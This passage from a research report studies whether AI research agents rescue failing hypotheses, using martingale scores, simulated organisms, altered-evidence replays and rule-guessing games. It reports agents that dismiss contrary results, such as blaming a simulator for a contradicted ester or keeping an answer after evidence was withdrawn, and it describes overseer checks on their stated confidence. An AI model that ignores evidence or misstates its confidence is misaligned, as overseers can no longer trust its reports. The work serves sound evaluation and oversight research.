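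The confirmed patches do not cancel the failed one either. Agent A can report gains on news and code, but it must also report that sorting did not help the larger model and that its explanation for that result failed a test.

### A budget as a stopping rule

Lakatos could not set a time limit because science has no end date, and nobody in 1860 could have known how long the chlorine anomaly would take to resolve. An agent's run, however, ends when its money or time runs out, and the agent then has to submit something. Every test of a patch also uses resources that could have gone to a rival hypothesis. The overseer can decide in advance how much of the budget a failing hypothesis may use.

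One possible rule allows three patches, funds one test of each, and grants three more patches for every confirmed novel prediction. An untested patch counts as unsuccessful, so an agent gains nothing by avoiding tests. Agent B would have had to stop after "Code is a special case". Agent A would have earned more patches with its first test and again with its third.

The price is that some sound hypotheses will have a run of bad luck. Suppose a patch to a sound hypothesis has a 50% chance of producing a confirmed prediction, and a patch to an unsound one has a 10% chance. If results are independent, the error rates depend on how many patches the overseer allows before the first success:

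| Patches allowed | Sound hypotheses dropped | Unsound hypotheses that earn more patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 41% |

The best row depends on the purpose. An overseer screening hundreds of ideas can accept losing a quarter of the sound ones. One deciding whether a particular hypothesis is true should allow more patches and demand riskier predictions, which lowers the 10%. Experience with the kind of task can help set the number of patches to allow. On Chip-Bench, for instance, later tries at an idea yielded much less than early ones.

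The overseer can recover part of the loss by recording a dropped hypothesis as shelved rather than refuted. A later run could reopen it by producing a new version with some confirmed new content, which is Lakatos's condition for a comeback. The new agent should get the ledger but not the old agent's reasoning, because agents that inherited most of a failed run seldom recovered in the experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues. Prout's hypothesis would have been shelved under almost any such rule, but Rutherford's school could still have reopened it.

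## Measuring whether stated confidence follows the evidence

If an agent keeps rescuing its hypothesis, its stated confidence will rise after good results and fail to drop after bad ones. Probability theory constrains how confidence should move on average, so a reader can look for this pattern across many runs without knowing which hypotheses are true.

### The martingale property

Suppose an agent gives the isopropyl ester a probability of 0.6 and is about to run a test. The test has a 95% chance of passing if the ester is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, so the overall chance of a pass is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the probability to 0.57/0.65, or 0.88, and a failure would lower it to 0.03/0.35, or 0.09. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is

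0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60,

which is where the agent started. A pass is more likely than a failure, but a failure would move the agent further. If the average had come to more than 0.6, the agent would already have had reason to be more confident, and should have raised its estimate before running the test.

This is the *martingale property*: a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next change of belief. If b₁ is the belief now and b₂ the belief after the next result,

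E[b₂ − b₁ | everything known now] = 0,

where E stands for the average over the possible results.

Now suppose the agent explains away every failure and keeps its confidence at 0.6. Its average confidence after the test is 0.57 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.78, so anyone who knows it does this can predict a rise of 0.18 before the test begins.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that satisfying the property is necessary but not sufficient for beliefs to be fully Bayesian. For example, an agent that never updates its beliefs satisfies it perfectly.

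### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure of belief entrenchment. They take many questions, record a model's belief b before some reasoning and the change Δb after it, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope of that line, which least squares gives as

M = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b).

If the average change is zero at every starting belief, as the martingale property requires, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which is entrenchment. For example, with a slope of 0.10, two beliefs that start at 0.4 and 0.6 end up 0.22 apart on average instead of 0.20. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle, which researchers usually interpret as overreaction to new information.

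He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of real events, some came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and some asked whether a conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A judge model, GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

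With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. These scores are per step, so their effect can compound. Over ten steps, a gap of 0.20 between two beliefs would grow to 0.29 at a score of 0.037 and to 0.53 at 0.103. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate lowered scores more, at least for forecasts, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

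Entrenchment was also associated with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above it at 0.04. This is a correlation across setups, although they describe it as causal, and they did not find it for paper decisions. The analysis also uses the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so it doesn't separate the harm of entrenchment from that of overreaction.

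### How a noisy judge makes a rational agent look irrational

A judge that reads confidence from text will sometimes read it too high or too low. If it happens to read a starting belief too high, the next reading is unlikely to contain the same error, so the belief seems to fall. A starting belief that is read too low seems to rise for the same reason. Both patterns lower the slope.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the judge's errors are independent with variance σ², a rational agent's slope comes out as

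−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²),

where Var(b) is the variance of the true beliefs. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for the true beliefs and 0.10 for the judge's errors, this is −0.01/(0.0625 + 0.01), or about −0.14. That is larger than any of the averages He and colleagues found, and in the opposite direction. An agent whose true slope was +0.10 would score −0.05 and look like an overreactor.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct for this by bringing in the reading before the current one. Write b₀, b₁ and b₂ for three readings in a row. The corrected score is

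Cov(b₂ − b₁, b₀) / Cov(b₁, b₀).

The error in b₀ does not appear in b₁ or b₂, so on average it no longer affects the result. In 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was +0.002, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

The correction needs three readings, so it cannot score an agent's first change of belief. It also assumes that errors in successive readings are unrelated. That assumption fails if a judge keeps misreading an agent's cautious tone as doubt. If the correlation is 0.5 between errors one round apart and 0.25 between errors two rounds apart, the rational agent in the example still gets a corrected score of about −0.04.

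### Overreaction in simulated laboratory campaigns

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to agents that choose experiments. They used seven datasets of measured results on proteins, chemical reactions, materials and catalysts. In one, the agent had to find the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, temperature and concentration. It picked five per round for ten rounds, and a lookup table supplied each result. The agents were built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7.

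They also varied how much the agent could draw on prior knowledge. One version of the task gave the real chemical names, another kept the chemical properties but replaced most names with labels, and a third disguised the problem completely, so that ligands became types of vehicle. After each round, a judge model read the agent's reasoning and estimated how likely the agent thought each option was to be the best. This analysis covers 1,350 campaigns on six of the datasets and excludes the seventh because beliefs about it were too hard to extract.

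The corrected slope was negative in all three versions of the task, so the agents appeared to overreact. A second measure also suggested overreaction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines the *movement* of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as b(1 − b). It proves that, on average, a rational reasoner's movement equals its reduction in uncertainty. In the ester example, both come to 0.14. Akke and colleagues found more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify. Augenblick and Rabin found the same in over three thousand human forecasters, whose beliefs moved 20% too much.

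Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to *context-stickiness*, a tendency to stay close to the data already in the prompt. The agents mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts, yet they mostly chose combinations similar to ones they had already tried. Instructing them to consider the whole search space did not significantly change how widely they searched. Removing the list of past results, while still letting them use a statistical tool fitted to those results, made their choices about as favourable to uncertain options as those of Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method. The effect on performance was mixed.

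That experiment is good evidence that the list of past results narrows an agent's search, but weaker evidence about overreaction, because Akke and colleagues report how removing the list changed the agents' choices, not how it changed their belief scores. It also suggests a risk in giving a new agent the ledger of a shelved hypothesis, since the agent may propose patches close to those already listed.

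An average can also hide a stubborn belief. GPT-5.4 overreacted on average, but in the task with 1,728 combinations, its existing beliefs led it to avoid the best ligand, an obscure one called CgMe-PPh. It chose CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its selections when the names were disguised and in 5.6% when it saw the real names. With the real names, it chose X-Phos, a much better-known ligand, 63.3% of the time.

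### Why the two studies disagree

| | He and colleagues | Akke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence between readings | None, only further reasoning | Results of new experiments |
| Subject of the belief | One yes-or-no question | Which of several options is best |
| Whose belief the judge reports | The judge's own, after each step | The agent's, after each round |
| Correction for noise | No | Yes |
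| Main finding | Entrenchment | Overreaction |

Noise cannot explain the disagreement, because it lowers slopes. Correcting for it would make the scores of He and colleagues more positive and widen the gap.

He and colleagues' scores could also have been inflated because the judge saw all the reasoning steps at once, although it was instructed to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones. If the ending influenced its first ratings, it would have rated beliefs too high at the start when they were about to rise. Suppose the first rating includes a tenth of the later change. With true beliefs that vary by 0.25 and changes that vary by 0.20, a rational agent would score about +0.06, which is similar to the scores they found. Their human raters agreed well with the judge but followed the same procedure, so this agreement doesn't rule out the problem.

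The negative slopes could also come from agents that start out overconfident but update correctly. Suppose an agent states 0.9 confidence in hypotheses that are right only 60% of the time, and then updates by Bayes' rule on the test described earlier. Its confidence falls to 0.76 on average, and a Martingale Score does not distinguish this from overreaction. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves a more general result. The average belief must stay constant only if the agent is right about how likely each kind of evidence is. Without that condition, almost any pattern of belief change is consistent with Bayes' rule. Akke and colleagues found that the stated beliefs were overconfident, but could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the agents or the judge.

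The two studies have no models in common, so differences between models may also matter. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was the least entrenched of those tested by He and colleagues, and all the agents in the belief analysis by Akke and colleagues used reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that saw the same experiments, and found that reasoning brought the models' beliefs much closer to the ideal in a game of twenty questions.

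The most plausible main cause of the overreaction is the arrival of new evidence. A model that only reasons can react only to its own arguments, whereas an agent in a campaign receives new numbers every round. The agents also overreacted when the disguised names left them almost no prior knowledge to use, so the amount of prior knowledge does not seem to explain the overreaction. A direct test would run the same models with the same judge and show the models new results in only half the runs.

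Research agents receive results, so they are closer to the situation Akke and colleagues studied. But an agent choosing between ligands loses little by dropping one. Neither study measured an agent that had committed to a claim and then had to decide whether to defend it, so they don't show how common rescue is.

### Using the score to look for rescue

A slope describes a collection of episodes and cannot show that any one patch was ad hoc. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and changes in belief have one of 0.20, the standard error of the slope is about 0.8/√n for n independent episodes. A slope of 0.10 is then two standard errors from zero only when n reaches about 250, and a single run may contain just five contrary results. The episodes also have to include favourable results. Confidence should fall after a contrary result, so scoring only those episodes would reveal predictable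 changes even in a perfectly rational agent.

Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record can sometimes reveal too much movement. If a belief starts at 0.5 and the truth eventually comes out, a rational reasoner has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, equivalent to about eleven swings of 0.5. They also prove that no such test exists for too little movement, because some kinds of evidence rationally produce a long series of tiny changes. A rescue usually shows up as too little movement. An agent that ignores a result, whichever way it points, also passes their test, so the test can miss evidence non-uptake.

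The slope can even have the wrong sign, making an agent that rescues every hypothesis look like a severe overreactor. Suppose an agent defends only hypotheses it thinks are probably true, with starting beliefs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. It runs the test from the ester example, updates correctly on each pass and excuses every failure. If its hypotheses are right as often as it expects, a belief of b rises by 0.75b(1 − b) on average. The rise is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 1, so the Martingale Score is −0.375.

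An overseer can detect this agent from the average change in its confidence in its own hypotheses, which is +0.125 per test when it should be zero. An overseer looking for rescue should therefore report the average change in belief in the core hypothesis alongside the slope. An agent that rescues only some of its hypotheses could still average zero if it starts overconfident, so the overseer also needs to check how often hypotheses at each level of confidence turn out to be right.

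#### When the hypothesis changes its meaning

All these calculations assume that both confidence readings are about the same claim, but a patch can change it. An agent that changes its claim from "easy passages first helps" to "the order of passages matters" can raise its confidence without any evidence, because the second claim is true whenever the first is. Narrowing the claim can have the same effect.

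Even when confidence is recorded honestly, evaluators must decide whether a revised hypothesis counts as a new one. In the crystal-structure run by Takahara and Mizoguchi where the agent refuted its own revision, confidence in both the original hypothesis and the revision fell after contrary evidence. If the two count as one hypothesis, its confidence also jumped from 0.14 to 0.58 without a new result to prompt the change.

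An overseer can avoid this by fixing the wording of the core hypothesis before the run and asking for the probability of that exact sentence after every result, whatever patches the agent has added. The overseer should ask about the main auxiliary assumptions in the same way. The stated probabilities may still differ from the beliefs that guide the agent's choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in early rounds of games, the beliefs models stated followed the evidence less closely than beliefs measured inside the model.

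For a single patch, these probabilities are most useful when compared with a calculation like Dorling's. With the earlier invented numbers for the chemistry agent, confidence in the ester should have fallen from 90% to 3.5% once the hydrogens failed to match. If the agent had still reported 85% and blamed the simulator, a reader could have asked what evidence about the simulator justified the difference.

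## Testing agents with known answers and altered evidence

An agent's stated confidence and the reasoning in its log are both self-reports. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* argues that no log of a single run can show whether the evidence drove the conclusion. If a run ends in the right answer, the same log could have come from an agent that would have answered differently had the data pointed elsewhere, or from one that would have given the same answer whatever the data were. To tell these agents apart, an overseer has to intervene. The overseer can set a problem whose answer the overseer already knows and see what the agent does with results that contradict a wrong hypothesis, or change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes too.

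### Organisms with a hidden fault

Gogleva and colleagues took the known-answer approach with the simulated organisms described earlier. Besides its genes, each organism has three external signals and three measurable traits. The hidden fault is a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that never switches off. All the names are invented, so an agent cannot rely on what it knows about real biology. The agent has a budget of 31 experiments, in which it can block or boost genes, or switch on signals, and see how the traits respond. It must name the fault before it tries any treatment, and it cannot change its diagnosis afterwards. Otherwise it could find a treatment by trial and error and make up a diagnosis to match. (The study calls a successful treatment a "rescue", which has nothing to do with ad hoc rescue.)

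Across 420 runs, all seven models cured organisms more often than they diagnosed them. Because the organisms are simulated, Gogleva and colleagues could calculate what any experiment would have shown under any fault, including experiments that no agent ran. They found that the available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. Models did no better at diagnosis when they ran more experiments. They named the right fault 26% of the time when they ran more than their own median, compared with 29% when they ran fewer.

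In 43 organisms, at least one wrong fault would have caused the same initial symptoms as the true fault, but an available experiment could distinguish the two. Gogleva and colleagues call an experiment *discriminating* if the values predicted under the two faults differ by more than 0.10 for some trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, barely more often than random choice would have (19.2%). In 91% of runs on these organisms, agents still got at least one discriminating result before the diagnosis, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those runs. The first discriminating result usually came early enough to use, since agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after it.

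The 91% reflects a little less badly on the agents than it seems to. A result counts as discriminating if it rules out any one of an organism's alternative faults, and these organisms have 2.3 on average. Some agents therefore had evidence against one wrong answer but not against the one they gave.

A narrower comparison avoids that problem. A signal that is stuck on can look like a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can tell them apart by switching on the suspected signal, which changes nothing if the signal was already on. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the simulation, reports 56 runs in which the true fault was a signal. Agents ran this test before their diagnosis in 36 of them, but only one of the 56 runs earned any credit, and it earned half. According to a note in the paper, later fixes to the simulation affect some results. The study of diagnosis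 and treatment used the same simulation, so its exact figures may change as well.

### Was the G008 run a rescue?

In the run described earlier, an agent blamed the gene G008 despite three results that fitted the true fault better. The full record makes this error look less blatant. None of the single-gene experiments before the diagnosis separated G008 from the true fault by the required 0.10, so none of the three results was conclusive.

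Weak results can still add up to strong evidence. Suppose each of the three results matched the true fault's prediction exactly and missed G008's by 0.05, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.025. Each result would favour the true fault by a factor of e², or about 7, and the three together by about 400. An agent could work this out only if it knew what each fault predicted.

After committing to G008, the agent ran an experiment that ruled that answer out. The trait measured 0.60, but a fault in G008 would have made it 0.79. By then the rules no longer allowed the agent to change its answer.

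The agent reported no patch, so the run still counts as evidence non-uptake and not as an ad hoc rescue. Under the decision procedure, each of the three results is too weak to count as a contradiction on its own, but together they are contrary evidence that the agent didn't use. If the agent had added "the readings are noisy", a reader would have had a patch to assess, but the diagnosis would have been just as wrong. A test with a known answer catches the wrong diagnosis whether or not the agent reports a patch.

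The run also shows the limits of a pattern that Gogleva and colleagues found in successful diagnoses. Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene or signal named it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that changed it in only one direction. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. The G008 agent tested the wrong gene just as thoroughly and learned nothing from it.

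### Replaying the records

To find out where the reasoning fails, Gogleva and colleagues took the log of one run for each of the 43 organisms, cut it just before the diagnosis, and gave it to all seven models as a plain list of experiments and results. They varied how much help the models got with it. Two simpler probes used single results instead of logs.

| Probe | What the model receives | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
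|---|---|---|
| 1 | One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| 2 | The same, with one fault named as the model's working hypothesis | 0.94–1.00 when it should revise; 0.74–1.00 when it should not |
| 3a | The whole log, two possible faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
| 3b | The whole log and two possible faults | 0.51–0.74 |
| 3c | The whole log only | 0.37–0.77 |
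| Live run | Whatever the model's own experiments found | 0.09–0.58 |

In probe 2, the models nearly always gave up a contradicted hypothesis, which they should not have done if they were unwilling to revise. In probe 3a they also found the decisive result among about twenty others. Accuracy dropped in 3b, where they had to work out for themselves what each fault predicted. The weakest models did no better there than guessing, which would score 0.50. The models had no hypothesis of their own to defend in that probe. The drop was about the same when Gogleva and colleagues repeated 3a and 3b with logs from a different model.

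Another comparison in the same data supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 42 of the 43 logs, named the right fault in 58% of its live runs on these organisms and in 58% of cases when it read the bare logs afresh. If attachment to its own hypothesis had been a major cause of its errors, reading the logs without that history should have helped. With only 43 organisms, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

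The case isn't complete, however. The working hypothesis in probe 2 is one line in a prompt, which is very different from a hypothesis that an agent has built its last twenty experiments around. In the whole-log probes, the models could write at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and were allowed to reason only briefly, so they may have lacked the space to derive predictions rather than the ability. Qwen 3.5's results are also hard to explain. It scored 0.53 when it chose between two faults but 0.77 when it had to name the fault without candidates, and trouble deriving predictions should have hurt it in both tasks.

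The models also made the opposite mistake. When the two faults predicted almost the same value, the correct answer in probe 1 was that the result could not distinguish between them. Models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. In probe 2, they switched hypothesis after such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. Training agents simply to revise more often would make this mistake more common.

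An overseer should have the rival predictions written down before the experiment. The preregistration entry described earlier has a line only for the core hypothesis's prediction, so it should have another for the main rival's. Where possible, code should calculate both predictions, because a model that cannot derive a prediction will enter a wrong one.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

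Real research has no simulator that knows the truth. The researchers behind *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* therefore worked with real data and edited them. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that settles it, such as which of four genes is most active in the cells that line blood vessels compared with all other cells. They then made three altered versions of the data:

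- The *null* version shuffles the cells and genes and renames the samples, which leaves the right answer unchanged.
- The *withdrawal* removes the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene.
- The *flip* makes the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

They recomputed the statistic on every version to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to remove accidental clues. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file, so they passed all versions, including the original, through the same program.

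Six agents took the test: three Claude models in Claude Code, two GPT-5.6 models in Codex, and Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. The three agents in Claude Code answered 95% of questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Null edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

When the evidence was missing, only 35% of these runs reported that the data could not decide the question, and 84% of those still gave the original answer. In one case, the researchers deleted PECAM1, the correct marker gene. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When the data pointed to a different option, 61% of runs switched to it and 30% kept the original answer. Overall, only 41% of runs answered correctly, responded to the missing evidence, and switched answers when the data pointed to a different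 option.

Part of this is due to the multiple-choice format. If three of four options clearly don't fit, choosing the fourth is sensible in an exam but much less safe in research, where the truth may not be on the list. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never with intact data. The share of credit they earned for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

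Prior knowledge explains much of the rest. On ten questions about genes, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed (94% and 91%). The share of runs in which the agents followed the flip rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents could already analyse the data when they saw the real gene names, but often relied on what they knew instead.

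An overseer can check whether an agent follows the evidence, even if it often gets the answer wrong, by comparing its answers before and after the evidence is altered. On a synthetic genetics problem, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, and as −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Both estimates were outside the permitted error, but the agent had followed the change in the data exactly.

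*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) also found that a question-answering agent handled edits to the evidence better when they left its meaning intact. The agent kept its answer in 92% of those cases, and it responded correctly in 69% of cases where an edit changed the meaning.

### When it is right to distrust the data

An agent that keeps its answer after a flip may have a good reason. One question asked which cells of the eye most strongly express RHO, the gene for rhodopsin, long known to be the light-sensitive protein of rod cells. In the flipped data, RHO expression was about 55 in cone cells and 0.8 in rods. Claude Sonnet 5 reported the conflict, said that the RHO column looked mis-annotated, and answered "rods", explaining that it had relied on known biology. Its suspicion was correct, because the researchers had moved the values.

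A calculation like Dorling's shows when such distrust is reasonable. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that RHO belongs to rods, and 1 in 200 data sets has a mislabelled column that would produce this pattern. Suppose also that the pattern would be certain if the agent were wrong about RHO. After seeing the data, the agent should still be 83% sure that RHO belongs to rods. If it had started at 90%, it should end at 4%. Most hypotheses that a research agent tests are new, and the agent should rarely be even 90% sure of one before the experiment.

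Decades of other evidence support Sonnet's patch, so the decision procedure would not classify it as ad hoc. The agent could also have tested the patch by checking other rod-specific genes, which should still be most active in rods if only one column is wrong.

This defence doesn't cover most of the runs that kept the original answer, because most never mentioned a conflict. It also can't explain why agents resisted flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. They followed those only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. But agents that kept the original answer usually acknowledged that the data didn't fully support it. Each run had to state how well the data supported its answer, and only 13% of those that kept the original answer after a flip reported full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the flip.

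An agent that followed every reversal would get the best possible score on this test but be easy to mislead. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) studies this risk by changing only what the agent's tools return, and notes that misleading evidence can redirect a whole search. An overseer should sort the responses to a flip into three groups: the agent follows the data, keeps its answer and gives a reason for doubting the data, or keeps its answer without mentioning the conflict. The third response is a fault. If the agent gives a reason, the overseer should judge it like any other patch.

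### Guessing a hidden rule

Other known-answer tests examine which experiments an agent chooses. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and to try triples like 8-10-12, which fit both rules, so they could not expose the mistake. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 eventually found it.

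Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models 80 games of this kind, with up to 45 tests in each. With the standard instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. For every 100 that fitted, the models proposed between 14 and 72 that did not. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%.

Psychologists used to call this preference confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that acting on it can be a good way to refute a hypothesis. A *positive test* examines a case that should have some property if the hypothesis is right, and a *negative test* examines a case that should lack it. In Wason's task, the guess lies entirely inside the true rule, so only a negative test can refute it. Only a positive test can refute a guess that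 is too broad. For example, if the true rule were "three consecutive even numbers" and the guess were "going up by two", the positive test 1-3-5 would get the answer "no" and refute the guess.

Outside the laboratory nobody knows which situation they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed how to estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute the hypothesis. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then

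chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − t)/t.

Suppose a training method helps on one data set in ten, and an agent claims to know which ones. A test on a data set where the agent predicts the method will help is nine times as likely to refute the claim as a test on one where it predicts the method will not. A reader who sees an agent running only the first kind of test, called a positive test, should therefore ask how common the predicted effect is before calling the agent biased.

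Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) took this into account in *FALSIFYBENCH*. In their games, the hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the opening examples come from a narrower one such as "vertebrate". They also had a model classify how each guess related to the true rule. For nearly all of the 12 models tested, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so negative tests were usually the right choice. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of 100 games. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.78), as expected in games designed to reward negative tests.

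The proportion of negative tests is a less reliable guide to a model's overall ability. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, the model's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of triples that broke its guess to triples that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

#### Instructions that helped

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in Opposites," the model has to take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In "Dual-Goal," it has to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think in Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. Among the five that answered directly, it rose from 19% to 25% with Think in Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

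Training on reasoning produced by "Think in Opposites" also helped. Afterward, the small model Qwen3-8B did better on a different puzzle about causes. It also solved 60% of one set of competition mathematics problems, up from 33% before the training, when it was told that its answers were wrong and given up to five more attempts. A larger model improved much less, and its gains were not statistically significant.

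Choosing better tests makes contrary results more likely but doesn't show how an agent will respond to them. These games also give a plain yes or no, so the agent has little to blame for a contrary result except its hypothesis. Gorman's version, in which people heard that a fifth of contradictory results might be errors, would come closer to testing for ad hoc rescue.

### Running the test on one's own agent

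An overseer can combine these methods to test an agent on its own work. Take the invented agent that claimed removing duplicate documents improves a language model. It measured a loss of 3.41 without duplicates and 3.38 with them, and blamed the learning rate. The overseer copies the record up to the point where those results arrive and prepares four versions:

1. The original, with a loss of 3.41 without duplicates.
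2. A null version with the same numbers but different file names.
3. A withdrawal, in which the run without duplicates crashed and produced no result.
4. A flip, with a loss of 3.35 without duplicates, which supports the hypothesis.

The overseer then restarts the agent from each version many times. If the agent endorses its hypothesis equally often whether the loss is 3.41 or 3.35, the result does not affect its conclusion. The overseer should also count how often the agent blames the learning rate. Some difference between the versions is reasonable, since an unexpected result is a reason to check the set-up. But if the agent calls the learning rate unsuitable in nearly every replay with 3.41 and never with 3.35, it is inventing the problem to fit the result, unless it can point to other evidence that the learning rate is unsuitable.

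#### Choosing where to cut

The best place to cut the log for detecting rescue is immediately after the contrary result arrives, before the agent comments on it. A later cut would leave the excuse in the log, where the replayed agent would see it. Gogleva and colleagues cut just before the diagnosis and removed the original agent's reasoning, which is better for testing whether a model can draw the right conclusion from everything in the log.

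The altered result must reach the agent before it relies on the original. *SSCBench* (2026) plants faults in the information agents get from their tools and checks whether evidence against a false fact arrives before the agent first uses that fact. It plants faults only in tasks the same agent has already solved without them, which makes a failure easier to attribute to the fault.

Nothing earlier in the record should contradict the edit. In the chemistry log, the overseer shouldn't make the simulator report three methyl hydrogens for an isopropyl group, because any chemist would know that the output was wrong. The overseer should edit the measured spectrum instead and replay the run from the beginning, since the agent had the spectrum from the start. Saved files need the same edit, because an agent that can open the old training log and find 3.41 may discover the change. A simpler option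 is to stop each replay after the agent interprets the result and before it runs anything else, though this doesn't show whether the agent would have tested its excuse.

#### How many repeats

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that step, and attributes every later difference to the missing document. This attribution is valid only if the agent would otherwise repeat the run exactly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the overseer also needs to replay the unaltered record several times.

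The number of replays needed depends on how large a difference the overseer wants to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

| Keeps hypothesis after a supporting result | Keeps hypothesis after a contrary result | Replays of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 70% | 62 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |

The altered-evidence study replayed each case three times for most of its agents, which is far too few to judge any single case. An agent that keeps its hypothesis half the time would keep it in all three replays one time in eight.

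Repeating one case also gives little information about how the agent handles others. In the altered-evidence study, Opus 5.5 followed the flip in 59% of 54 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 80%. If the runs had been independent, the interval would have been about 46% to 72%. It was wider because there were only 18 questions and the agent tended to respond the same way to repeats of the same question. The 54 runs contain about as much information as 22 independent ones, so after the first few replays it is better to add new cases.

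#### Checking the scoring

The scoring also needs to be tested. An early version of the program that scored treatments in the simulated organisms gave two-thirds of full marks for doing nothing when only one of the three traits was abnormal. After a reviewer found the error, Gogleva and colleagues corrected it and added a no-treatment control.

A model that judges the replays should do more than compare them with the original answer. In the altered-evidence study, judges that had the official answer usually scored agents that followed the flipped data lower than agents that ignored the flipped data. Telling the judges that agreement with the official answer was not enough reversed this pattern.

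#### When the agent does not respond

If the agent keeps its hypothesis after a contrary result, the overseer can repeat the replay and include what the hypothesis and its main rival each predict for that experiment. If the agent now revises its hypothesis, it had probably failed to work out the predictions, and the remedy is to calculate them in advance. If it still keeps the hypothesis, that failure no longer explains why, and the overseer should look for a patch to the hypothesis and ask what supports the patch.

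## Applying the criteria to documented agent runs

Anyone applying the decision procedure to a real run will seldom have the complete log, because researchers usually publish only a summary and a few quotations. Kirgis and colleagues released the logs of one of their two main runs but withheld those of the other, which concerns an unpublished paper. Apart from one chemistry log, the evidence for the verdicts below comes from such published accounts, so the full logs could overturn some verdicts.

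The chemistry log comes from Ríos-García and colleagues' published collection and records the agent's own words. The agent acknowledged the contradiction (questions 1 and 2 of the procedure) but submitted the ester and blamed the simulator (questions 3 and 4). It never checked whether the simulator miscounts hydrogens in known compounds (questions 5 and 6), and there is no chemical reason to expect a doubled count (question 7).

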